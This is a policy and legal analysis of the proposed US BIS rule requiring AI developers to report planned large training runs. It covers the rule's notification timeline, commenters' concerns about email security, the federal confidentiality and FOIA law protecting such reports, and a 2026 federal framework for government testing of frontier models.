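BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The estimate went as low as zero because the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. With so few companies, removing a company's name from a report would give little protection. Someone who read that an unnamed developer would start a run in September would have at most 15 companies to consider, and the size of the cluster might identify which one it was.

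### From notification to detailed answers

On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, companies would have notified BIS of the activities they planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions covering the four kinds of information in the order, and any others it chose to add. The company would have had 30 days to reply, then 14 days to correct the reply if BIS found it incomplete, or seven days if BIS only wanted something clarified.

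A company that had notified BIS of a training run or a cluster but had no further plans would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

The table uses the example of a company that decided in March to start a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations on 1 September. It assumes that BIS took a week to send its questions, because the proposed rule set no deadline for that step.

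| Date | Step | Days before training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The company notifies BIS of the planned run | 139 |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions | 132 |
| 22 May | The company's detailed answers are due | 102 |
| 15 July | The company lists the run again in its next notification | 48 |
| 1 September | Training starts | 0 |

BIS would have had the company's detailed answers for more than three months before training began, and so would an intelligence service that copied them in May.

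If a company planned a run well in advance, BIS would learn of it about three to six months before it began, depending on where the start date fell between reports. BIS defined the reporting window in two slightly different ways. In the proposed rule, the six months ran from the notification, so the April report would cover runs planned to start by 15 October. In the accompanying explanation, they ran from the end of the quarter, which would move the cutoff to 30 September.

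Late decisions would have left a larger gap. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run on 10 May, it would not have to notify BIS until 15 July, 66 days after training had begun. By then, a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster at the threshold could have been over for a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in California, pointed out that the schedule might encourage companies to start risky runs just after a report. It wanted them to report unexpected plans promptly, for example within one business week. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule, because sudden breakthroughs could happen between reporting dates.

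### An email address for "extremely sensitive" information

BIS acknowledged in the proposal that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. But under the proposed rule, companies would send their quarterly notifications to an ordinary email address at the bureau. BIS did not mention encryption, a secure website or any limit on who could open the mailbox, although hackers had stolen email from the Commerce Department the year before.

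Companies might have sent their detailed answers more securely, because BIS said it would prescribe the form and manner in instructions to each company. The known weakness was therefore in the notifications, and a single notification might not have revealed much. A cautious company could have written only that it planned a run above the threshold. Without the start date, the exact compute or the speed of the cluster, a reader could not have estimated the release date from that notification.

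The whole mailbox would have been more valuable than any single message. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would send 60 messages a year, including confirmations that they had no plans. An intruder with continuing access could have seen which developers had scheduled a large run, which had dropped one since the last quarter and which had nothing planned. In 2024, when hardly any model had crossed the threshold, a company's first notification would have been news in itself.

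An attacker who read a company's emailed notification to BIS could also have used it to obtain the more detailed material. The company would have been expecting questions from BIS about its training plans and security, which it was legally required to answer within 30 days, so the attacker could have posed as BIS and sent a false questionnaire. The company could have protected itself by checking with a known official before replying, but the rule did not provide for such a check.

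BIS told commenters on the rule how to protect confidential business information, but the proposal had no comparable instructions for a developer's training plans. Commenters were told to mark every page containing confidential information and to supply a separate public version. BIS advised them to print and scan the public version, because readers can sometimes recover text blacked out in a digital file.

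### What commenters wanted BIS to do about storage

Industry groups and AI safety organisations disagreed about how much companies should report, but several of them objected to email or proposed something safer. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) explained the problem most fully. People often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a separate email, so an intruder who can read the inbox can open the attachment. SIIA suggested that BIS might model its system on a portal run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, through which software suppliers attest to their security practices. Citing recent breaches of government-held information, SIIA also wanted BIS to isolate the reports from other systems, control who could open them and make them hard to copy out, wherever they were kept.

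The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) recommends an encrypted file-sharing platform instead of email. The advocacy group supported the rule and its quarterly schedule, so the objection to email was not just a way for companies to resist reporting.

CCIA, another technology trade group, also asked for something safer than email in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. It asked BIS to describe its security protocols in the rule, which would let companies judge them before submitting anything. Publishing the general standards would probably do little harm, but a full description of the defences could help an intruder.

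CCIA and SIIA both asked for data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the information that a stated purpose requires. SIIA wanted BIS to request only records closely connected to national defence, and argued that asking for too much would make the useful information harder to find. Collecting less would also reduce the work for companies and the harm from a theft of BIS's records.

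Three of the groups also worried that the reports could be disclosed lawfully under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, subject to exemptions. CCIA wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), asked BIS to keep the reports confidential, secure and exempt from FOIA. BIS had promised to treat them as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, but had not said how this would apply to a FOIA request.

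IAPS was more concerned that BIS would share too little. It proposed that BIS pass safety-critical information to other bodies, with clear criteria for who should receive what. BIS could label reports on a given issue for release to certain recipients over a set period, or act as a clearing house that sorted reports before sending them on. The Center for AI Policy suggested regular meetings with the Defense Department's AI office. BIS already carried out surveys at the request of other agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security and NASA, so it was likely to pass on some information anyway. The proposal did not list the agencies that would see the AI reports.

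### MIRI's case against thin reports

MIRI agreed that the information was extremely sensitive, but it warned BIS not to use this as an excuse for insufficient reporting or oversight. It said some discoveries about how to train models were comparable to weapons designs, and it expected foreign states to try to steal them. MIRI argued that the government still needed the information to prepare for dangerous systems and, if necessary, stop them, and should therefore protect different kinds of information to different degrees.

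MIRI suggested questions that would have made the reports much fuller. Developers would have reported the number and type of chips in each cluster, planned expansions with dates, and the share of computing power used for training. They would also have described new training methods, unpublished efficiency gains and recent security incidents, and shared their internal forecasts of what future models could do and when. BIS could have asked for all of this without changing the proposed rule, because the rule did not limit its questions to the topics it listed.

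Some of these items would help the government much more than others. Belfield argues that officials can check a forecast against a run's dates and compute, which is a good reason to collect forecasts. MIRI also wanted details of employees who had recently left a developer, especially those who had had access to sensitive information, to help BIS judge the risk of leaks to foreign companies or governments. But a foreign intelligence service that obtained this list would know whom to approach. MIRI warned more generally that a leak of what BIS collected would be a large security liability for data centres.

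The warning against reports with too little detail is persuasive for forecasts and test results, because BIS could not do what the order required without them. It is less persuasive for the names of former employees or the detailed layout of a cluster's defences. BIS could have sent an inspector to read such records on the company's premises and judge whether the company was secure, without keeping a copy.

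### How often to report

CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. All three argued that BIS had underestimated the work. BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The Center for AI Policy thought the cost was minimal compared with that of building large models.

According to the Chamber, preparing a report would involve lawyers and the teams that run the clusters, design and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for computing. If different teams hold the facts, writing the report creates a single document that someone can steal from the company as well as from BIS. Belfield's view that reporting adds little work may still be right about each fact separately.

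Less frequent reports would mean fewer documents, but they would also give the government less notice. With reports only on 15 April and 15 October, and the same six-month window, BIS might learn of a run only the day before it started. With one report each April, it would get no advance notice of runs that began between mid-October and mid-April. A run that started on 1 November would first appear in a report 165 days later, when it might already have finished. MIRI considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient.

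BIS could have closed the gap in annual reports by asking for plans a whole year ahead. For most of the year, a thief would then have found older and less reliable information, but in the weeks after each report, the thief could have seen the company's plans further ahead than in any quarterly report. An intelligence service that needs many months to recruit someone might prefer that. The trade groups had a good case on workload, but annual reports would not necessarily be safer.

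### What happened to the rule

At the end of 2024, BIS still intended to finish the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published on 30 December, lists it at the final rule stage in the Commerce Department's plans. Trump revoked the order three weeks later. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) records the text only as a proposal, and there is no sign that BIS issued a final version.

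BIS also did not promptly remove the reporting rule from its plans. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the agenda again listed the rule at the final rule stage, more than seven months after the revocation. The agenda also included a plan to rescind a different Biden-era rule, on exports of AI technology. The reporting rule had never taken effect, so BIS had nothing to rescind, and its entry was probably left over from the previous administration rather than a sign that BIS planned to continue with it.

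Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's 2026 summary of a later agenda, does not list the reporting rule among those that Commerce was still working on, had completed or had withdrawn. But the firm selected rules that affect international trade, so it may have left this one out.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but not the legal power BIS had used. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 executive order delegated it to Commerce. BIS could use it to survey AI developers again, possibly without a long approval process. Federal agencies normally need permission from the White House budget office before they survey companies. According to BIS's justification for its industry surveys, it used to seek this permission separately for each one, which could take a considerable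 time. It had planned to run the AI reports under a general permission it already held. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Such a law would have survived the change of president, and Congress could also have used it to set rules for storage and deletion.

### What happened to the survey answers

No public document describes what BIS did with the answers to the 2024 survey. It may have kept, archived or destroyed them, and may have passed some to other agencies first. The companies may have received private assurances, but nobody has published any.

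There is some evidence that BIS meant to keep the survey answers. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only what had changed, so BIS would have needed the original answers for as long as the quarterly reports continued. It proposed no date for deleting the answers or the reports. Revoking the order ended the duty to supply new information but did not by itself require BIS to delete what it already had. The confidentiality rules in the Defense Production Act do not depend on the order, so they should still apply to whatever remains.

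If the answers still exist, they have lost much of their value. A rival or a trader in December 2026 would gain nothing from a plan to train a model in the summer of 2024, and the large clusters of that time are small by current standards. The descriptions of how each company protected its training and its model weights may have kept more of their value, because a company can replace its best model several times in three years while keeping the same buildings and suppliers and many of the same procedures for vetting staff.

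## US federal law on keeping company information confidential

If BIS still has the answers to its 2024 survey, federal law limits what officials may do with them. Two statutes make it a crime to disclose certain company information, and exemptions in FOIA let agencies refuse public requests for it. These laws protect confidential business information and trade secrets. Confidential business information is commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to a government on the understanding that it will stay private. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training date is easier to classify as confidential business information, because courts applying FOIA usually reserve "trade secret" for things like formulas and production methods.

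| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds | Penalty in the text | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information the government obtains under section 705, if the President deems it confidential or the company asks for confidentiality | Any person | Up to one year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both | The President finds that withholding it is against the interest of the national defense |
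| Trade Secrets Act | Information officials receive through their work about a company's trade secrets, operations, finances and similar matters | Federal officers and employees, and a few other groups | Up to one year in prison, a fine, or both, and loss of the job | Another law authorises the disclosure |
| FOIA Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 | Classified information, information that another statute protects, and confidential commercial information | Agencies answering requests | None for releasing exempt information | Agencies may release exempt information unless another law forbids it |

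### The ban in the Defense Production Act

Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, gives the government the power to demand information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used that power for its survey, and subsection (d) protects the information obtained with it. A BIS regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, deems every survey answer confidential, so a company gets this protection even if it doesn't ask for it.

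The exception is broad. The regulation gives the head of BIS, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, the President's power to allow disclosure. The Act defines national defense to include homeland security, energy production and space. The Under Secretary could decide, for example, that keeping the start date of a very large training run from electricity companies would harm homeland security. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires the Under Secretary to warn the developer first, publish reasons or consider what the developer would lose.

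Section 705(d) restricts publication and disclosure, but not misuse by officials who are entitled to read the answers. On its page about industry surveys, BIS promises that individual answers will not affect an organisation's chances of government funding, and says it wants forecasts only for aggregate statistics. These assurances address misuse more directly, but they are not in the regulation, and BIS could presumably change them by editing the page.

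BIS can also learn a developer's plans from its suppliers. Under the regulation, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from answering a survey. A cloud company could therefore have to tell BIS that a developer had reserved a large cluster from September, even if it had promised to keep this secret.

### The risk that the ban will expire

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the few exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the latest extension, would move the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the resulting law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's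 *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programmes the law extends.

The same law funds the government until 11 December. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a 3 December article by the law firm Akin, reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another funding extension, to 31 March. Congress could renew the Defense Production Act in the funding bill, as it did in September, but would have to do so explicitly.

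It is unclear whether section 705(d) would still protect information that BIS already held if the Act lapsed. The President may collect information under section 705 for two years after the Act ends, which suggests that Congress wanted the section to outlast the rest of the Act, but the expiry clause covers section 705 too. The Act preserves prosecutions for offences committed before a lapse, but does not settle whether an official could be prosecuted for disclosing a report during one. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the Act lapsed from October to November 2025, when BIS may still have had the survey answers.

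A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would raise the fine in section 705(d) to $100,000. This would change less than it seems to, because general federal sentencing law already allows fines for individuals who commit crimes of this grade of up to $100,000, or twice the profit if that is more. The bill would probably have more effect on what BIS could collect, because it would stop the government from using section 705 to obtain personal information that could substantially harm an individual if leaked. That might rule out MIRI's proposal that developers give BIS details of employees who recently left.

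### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, has no expiry date. It applies whether the government compelled a company to provide the information or the company volunteered it. It covers much more than trade secrets, including a company's "processes, operations, style of work" and the amount of its spending. The start date of a training run would probably count as information about operations, and the price of a cluster as information about spending.

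The two criminal laws mainly apply to deliberate disclosure. Section 705(d) punishes only wilful violations. The Trade Secrets Act does not mention wilfulness, but in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) a federal appeals court held that officials violate it only if they know the information is confidential. An official who knew that a report was confidential but sent it to the wrong address by mistake would probably not be guilty under section 705(d), and prosecutors might struggle to win a case under the Trade Secrets Act, even though the developer would have lost control of the report.

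Neither law punishes an official who trades on a developer's training date without disclosing it to anyone, though the official may be breaking securities law or ethics rules. Congress has set stricter rules for crop information. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1902, an official who leaks unpublished crop information that could affect prices, or speculates on it, can go to prison for up to ten years.

Prosecutions under the Trade Secrets Act are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, showed two in roughly the first eleven months of the 2026 fiscal year. Officials may seldom disclose company information, or agencies may seldom find out who did it, so the low number is weak evidence that the threat of prison deters disclosure.

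### What an agency can withhold under FOIA

An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a FOIA request, and must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Three of these exemptions could protect an advance report.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, a sensitive advance report can be classified only if an authorised official decides that the information belongs to a listed category, such as scientific or economic matters relating to national security, and can describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The government must also have produced the information, or own or control it, which may be easier to show for an agency's analysis of a developer's plan than for the plan itself. An agency can classify a record after someone requests it, but only if a senior official takes part in or directs the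 decision.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically protects. That statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information. Section 705(d) probably qualifies, because it applies to a particular type of information and sets a criterion for releasing it. But it does not mention FOIA, whereas section 721 of the same Act, on foreign investment in US companies, expressly exempts companies' filings from FOIA. A requester could argue that Congress would have done the same in section 705 if it had meant to, and that companies can bring almost anything within section 705(d) by asking for confidentiality. CCIA and SIIA therefore had good reason to ask BIS for a clear answer.

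In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Trade Secrets Act does not qualify under Exemption 3, partly because the Act covers nearly every kind of business information.

Exemption 4 is the most useful one for companies. It protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from a person, which can be a company, and that is "privileged or confidential", as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019). According to training slides from the Department of Justice, the information stays protected when an official summarises it. If a memo repeated a developer's start date, that part of the memo would be exempt. An official's own estimate of the release date is a harder case because it is partly the official's work, even if a reader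 could work out the developer's figures from it.

### The Argus Leader test

FOIA does not define "confidential". According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Reshapes FOIA Exemption 4*, courts used a test from the 1974 case *National Parks* for 45 years. If the government had compelled a company to hand over information, the company had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In 1992, the D.C. Circuit adopted an easier test for voluntary submissions, which protected information if the company would normally keep it from the public. Before 2019, an AI developer would therefore have found it easier to protect a training date it had volunteered than one it had been compelled to submit.

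The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps. The newspaper won in the lower courts, and the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took the case to the Supreme Court. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court based its decision on the facts that retailers did not normally disclose these figures and that the government had long promised to keep them private.

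According to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential "at least" when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). Justice Breyer, writing for the minority, agreed that the old test was too strict but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

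The words "at least" leave open whether private information stops being confidential if a company gives it to the government without any assurance of privacy. Slides by the American Society of Access Professionals, whose members work on information requests, quote the Court's explanation that it did not need to decide this because the retailers had an assurance. The Court did require the owner to keep the information private in every case.

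On 3 October 2019, the Department of Justice told agencies how to handle such cases under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (Notice & Comment, *Food Marketing Institute*). Officials should treat information as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and nothing indicated, when the company submitted it, that the government would publish it (Mondaq, *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*). Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* reads this as confirming that a company does not currently need an assurance of confidentiality.

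A judge could disagree, because the guidance binds officials but not courts. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Eases Path To Protecting Confidential Information From FOIA Disclosure* advises companies to ask for an assurance up front until the courts settle the point. An AI developer could do this in one sentence of the email that contains the training date, which would remove the argument the Court left open.

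Harm still matters under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which Castellano (2022), in a guide to Exemption 4, names as another major change in this area. Under the Act, an agency may use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. An agency could easily explain the harm from releasing the date of a run that starts in three months, but would find this much harder for a run that started in the summer of 2024. It might then have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act, which has no time limit.

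### How a company can block a release

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, lets companies object before a federal agency releases their confidential information. A company can mark information as confidential when it submits it or soon afterwards. If someone requests a record containing that information and the agency thinks it may have to release it, the agency must notify the company and give it a reasonable time to respond. If the agency rejects the company's objections, it must explain why in writing and give the date it intends to release the record, so that the company can go to court before then.

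The agency does not have to notify the company if it has already decided to refuse the request. Companies also cannot enforce the order in court, although agencies have adopted the procedure in their own regulations. More seriously for AI developers, the notice goes to whoever submitted the information. If a cloud company had told BIS about a developer's reservation, BIS would notify the cloud company, and the developer might not be told.

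*Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) established how a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its information, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. Chrysler had to give the government information about its workforce because it held federal contracts, and it sued when an agency decided to release some of it. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler could not sue under FOIA, because the exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but don't require them to. It also could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because that is a criminal law. But it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, and argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

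The Court also rejected the government's main defence, which was that the Labor Department's own disclosure regulations authorised the release. Congress had not given the department the necessary power. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Trade Secrets Act just by writing a rule that permits disclosure.

In *CNA Financial*, the D.C. Circuit strengthened these suits by holding that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4. Once a company shows that its information is confidential under Exemption 4, officials generally have no discretion to release it unless another law authorises them to. The company may need a preliminary injunction to stop the release while the court considers the case, because a later win would do little for a developer whose training date had already been published.

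### A request for a training date

Suppose a developer plans to start a training run on 1 September 2027, and a journalist asks an agency on 1 June for any record of the start date. The agency would normally have until 30 June to decide on the request, nine weeks before the run starts.

If BIS had obtained the date in a compulsory survey, it could refuse to release it by citing section 705(d) under Exemption 3. If a court rejected that argument, Exemption 4 should still apply, because the developer had kept the date private and the regulation had promised confidentiality. The Trade Secrets Act would then forbid BIS to release the date voluntarily. BIS would not need to classify it. The developer's position would be much weaker if it had already announced the date, for example to impress investors, because the date would no longer be private.

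If the developer had volunteered the same date to CAISI, section 705(d) would not apply, because CAISI would not have obtained the date under section 705. Exemption 4 would do most of the work, and the result could depend on what CAISI had said when it received the date:

- If CAISI had promised confidentiality, the case would closely resemble *Argus Leader*, and the developer should win.
- If CAISI had said nothing, the Justice Department's guidance would favour withholding, but a court could still decide that an assurance was necessary.
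- If CAISI had warned that it might publish the information, the developer would probably lose, even if it had never told anyone else.

A formal cooperative research agreement would help the developer, because federal law on such agreements separately forbids agencies from disclosing a partner's confidential commercial information. Overall, compulsory reports have stronger legal protection than voluntary ones. The opposite was true before 2019, and the change gives developers an odd incentive to volunteer less.

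In both cases, the agency would still have to release any part of the record that it could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Blacking out only the start date would not keep it secret, because the journalist could estimate it from the planned end date, the training compute and the cluster speed. An official who did not realise this would need the developer to check the redactions.

Delay might protect the developer as effectively as any exemption. Agencies often miss the 20-day deadline, and if this request took six months, training would have begun before the journalist received an answer.

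### Requests from Congress

FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department has long interpreted "Congress" here to mean the House, the Senate and their committees, so it treats a member who asks alone like any other requester. A committee can also issue a subpoena.

The criminal laws are less clear about disclosure to Congress. Section 1906, which protects bank examination reports, expressly allows disclosure when Congress or a court orders it. The Trade Secrets Act has only its general exception for disclosures authorised by law, and section 705(d) does not mention Congress. Read literally, section 705(d) would let BIS refuse a committee's request unless the Under Secretary made the national defense finding. A committee would reply that Congress does not give up its power to investigate by passing a general confidentiality rule.

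Case law gives some support to the committee. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give a House subcommittee a company's data on gas reserves, although the commission could not make trade secrets public. The court would not assume that the subcommittee would publish the data.

But once a committee has a report, the developer has little legal protection against publication. FOIA does not apply to Congress, and Executive Order 12600 does not require an agency to warn a company about a congressional request. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, such as a senator reading a training date aloud at a hearing. Akin notes that Democratic majorities will take over Congress in January 2027, and committees controlled by the party opposing the president usually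 have more reason to demand the administration's files.

### Sharing between agencies

Sharing a report with another agency is not a release under FOIA, so the developer receives no notice of it. The Trade Secrets Act probably allows sharing for an authorised official purpose. It is harder to determine whether "disclosed" in section 705(d) includes sharing with another agency.

A paragraph that Congress added to section 705 in 1953 suggests that the section's general ban on disclosure does not restrict sharing between agencies. The paragraph protected information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War. It barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress did not use those words in the general ban. On the other hand, telling another department is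 a disclosure in ordinary English, and Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992 without explaining in the text what the general ban should mean. Still, BIS's surveys for other agencies would make little sense if it could not tell those agencies anything.

When one federal agency gives information it has collected to another, the Paperwork Reduction Act makes officials at the second agency subject to the same disclosure penalties as officials at the first. The first agency's passwords, access lists and network defences do not carry over, so a report can keep the same legal protection but become much easier to steal. If a federal agency passed a report to a state, the state's public-records law could also apply.

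### Courts and contractors

A training date could also come out in a lawsuit. One party may request government records during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and a FOIA exemption does not automatically block the request. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read the records, often to lawyers and expert witnesses. The order helps protect the date, but each of those readers has a copy, and evidence is harder to keep secret once a case goes to trial.

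A statute can block discovery if it is strict enough. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Census Act protected address lists from both a FOIA request and discovery. The Census Act sets detailed limits on who may see individual answers and what they may do with them. Section 705(d) is much shorter and allows disclosure in the interest of national defense, so a court might not read it as strictly.

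The two criminal laws differ more clearly in how they apply to contractors. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officers and employees, people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, certain Justice Department agents, and private-sector staff formally assigned to an agency. An engineer at a company hired to run an agency's email system is not normally in any of these groups. Section 705(d) applies to "any person", so it would cover that engineer if the email contained a compulsory report. If the report were voluntary, the developer would mostly have to rely on the agency's contract with the company and on general laws against stealing trade secrets.

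### Why a legal ban does not stop theft

A ban on disclosure deters people who know about it, can expect to be caught and have something to lose. That describes most officials. An official with a career and a pension has good reason not to send the date of a training run to a friend at a rival company, even if prosecutions are rare. The mandatory dismissal under the Trade Secrets Act is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

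The United States usually cannot arrest a foreign intelligence officer who works from an office in another country, although stealing a trade secret for a foreign government can bring 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act, and breaking into a federal computer is also a crime. Section 705(d) also describes spying poorly, because a spy who copied an advance report and used it only to plan an operation would not publish it or disclose it outside the spy's own service.

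Neither section 705(d) nor the Trade Secrets Act requires an agency to encrypt a report, limit the number of copies or delete it after the training run. Separate federal law requires agencies to secure their systems in proportion to the risk, but an official who follows every confidentiality rule can still store the report on a server that an intruder has already breached. Classifying the report would restrict it to vetted readers, approved storage and separate networks, and some leaks would carry prison terms of up to ten years. It would also make the report harder for CAISI's testers and other civilian officials to use.

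Companies have few remedies if someone steals their information from an agency. A reverse-FOIA suit can stop the agency from releasing a record, but it cannot stop an intruder who already has it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets after a statute had guaranteed their confidentiality, and that the Trade Secrets Act alone was not such a guarantee. A developer that had reported under section 705 might be able to use that ruling if officials published its plans. It would have a much weaker claim if hackers took them, because the government would not have chosen to disclose anything.

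## The undisclosed federal testing framework of 2026

Since President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, the federal government has learned about unreleased models mainly through agreements with their developers. Section 705(d) does not protect information that companies volunteer, so developers depend more on the terms they can negotiate. For the most powerful models, those terms are supposed to be in a seven-page framework that the White House finished by 1 August 2026 and refuses to publish. Participating companies have read it, but they could not scan or photograph the final text.

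### Testing agreements with five developers

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to work with it on testing. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, but according to Tom's Hardware its main job stayed much the same. It tests models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. Congress has not passed a law establishing CAISI, so the White House can presumably change its role or decide who else sees its files without new legislation.

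In the May announcement, NIST said that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The interagency TRAINS Taskforce also gives regular feedback. Involving other agencies probably improves the tests, but it also means more people know that a model exists and roughly when it will be ready. The announcement does not include the confidentiality terms, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long CAISI keeps a developer's information or what visiting testers may tell their own agencies.

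CAISI has shown some interest in limiting the data it sees. In March 2026, it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

### Section 3 of the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing process. They had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. At least six offices were therefore involved before any developer had submitted a model.

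Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at hacking and similar tasks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that is very useful for making biological weapons but poor at hacking might not be covered.

Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with three parts. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires protections for only one of them.

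| What a developer can do | What it might reveal | Protections the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a model under development is covered | Training plans and expected capability | None named |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The model and its approximate release date | "Appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure |
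| Help the government choose the trusted partners | Names of customers | None named |

The consultation on models under development comes closest to an advance report. Officials cannot benchmark a model before it is trained, so a developer that wanted an early answer would have to describe the planned training run, probably including its compute, data and expected capability.

Government testing could delay a release, so developers have good reason to ask early, but they have little idea where the threshold is. One source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the government's definition amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. A developer that cannot tell whether its next model is covered may consult officials sooner, and tell them more, than it would under a clear rule.

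The order counts the 30-day access period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before public release. News reports often describe it instead as the 30 days before public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 1 March 2027 could give the government access from 30 January, and public release might come well after 1 March. OpenAI, for example, gave trusted partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. If the framework had existed and OpenAI had used the full 30 days, officials would have had the model 43 days before the public did.

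The order requires several protections, including limits on use, the most direct safeguard against misuse, but it does not define any of them. The framework was meant to define them, and it may also extend them to the consultations and the choice of partners.

### What binds the government

Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause, but here it leaves developers with little public assurance. A developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they failed to provide "appropriate" confidentiality.

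A contract could give a developer stronger rights, because section 5(c) applies only to the order. For example, if CAISI made a binding promise in an agreement to delete a developer's information after testing, the developer could try to enforce it. The framework itself would be harder to use in court. Axios reports that companies are essentially relying on their memory of it, so companies without signed agreements would struggle to prove what officials had promised.

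General statutes such as the Trade Secrets Act apply regardless of what the framework contains, but they mainly restrict disclosure. They would not necessarily stop an official from considering one developer's training plan when deciding how quickly to clear a competitor's model.

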